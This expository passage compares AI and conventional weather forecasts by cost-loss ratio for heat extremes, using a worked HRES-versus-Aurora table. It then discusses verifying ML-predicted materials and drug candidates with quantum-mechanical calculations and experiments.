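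*GenCast* (2023) gives the example of heatwave relief supplies that cost one-twentieth of the harm they would prevent. The cost-loss ratio C/L is then 0.05, so if the forecast probabilities are reliable, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5 per cent.

The ratio can change which model is better, as Biegert and colleagues' error rates for heat records in 2022 show. For every 100 records, HRES caught 53 and issued about 151 warnings, while Aurora caught 27 and issued about 38. The table gives the expense per 100 records, counting the loss from an unprotected record as 1 and assuming that protection prevents the whole loss.

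| Strategy | Protection costs 10% of the loss | Protection costs 50% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow HRES | 62 | 123 |
| Follow Aurora | 77 | 92 |
| Never protect | 100 | 100 |

HRES is better if protection costs less than about 23 per cent of the loss, and Aurora is better between about 23 and 71 per cent. Above that, ignoring both is cheaper.

In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecast*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with AIFS for cities exposed to weather hazards and found the same pattern. In some southern European cities, HRES was better when protection was cheap because it caught more events, while AIFS was better when protection was expensive because it raised fewer false alarms. The results also depended on how losses accumulate over repeated events and on penalties for false alarms that make people stop trusting warnings. The comparison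 used about a year of five-day forecasts, which is a short period for judging rare extremes.

Probabilities make a forecast useful to more people because each user can choose how likely an event must be before they act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an ensemble for predicting unusually warm weather one day ahead. The single forecast was worth using at cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble from 0.01 to 0.71. Users still need the probabilities to be accurate for the extremes that concern them.

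### Checking candidates before relying on them

In materials research, scientists can check doubtful predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. Liu and colleagues used disagreement between potentials to choose which tungsten structures to check this way. They accepted the potentials' predictions where disagreement was low and recalculated the rest. A new potential trained on the combined data was about as accurate as one trained entirely on quantum-mechanical calculations, but needed 4 per cent as many of them. The potentials disagreed strongly on most of the extremely compressed structures in the test, so the method identified most of these unfamiliar cases.

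This approach saves computation but relies on the warning signal to find the errors. A candidate chosen by a search needs a check even if the signal is low, because the search may have found a case where both the prediction and the signal are wrong. The quantum-mechanical calculation is also approximate, so a material that passes it may still fail in the laboratory. For a drug, the decisive check is usually an experiment that tests whether it binds.

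Rathkopf argues that people should judge the reliability of the whole scientific workflow, including its checks, rather than that of the AI model alone. A model that sometimes invents structures can still contribute to reliable research if scientists filter out its errors before using the results. But they can do this only where they already know enough about the subject to recognise an error.

A laboratory that tests only the highest-ranked molecules will discover how far the model overrates them, but not how many good molecules it ranked too low. Also testing a few randomly chosen molecules would help measure both kinds of error.
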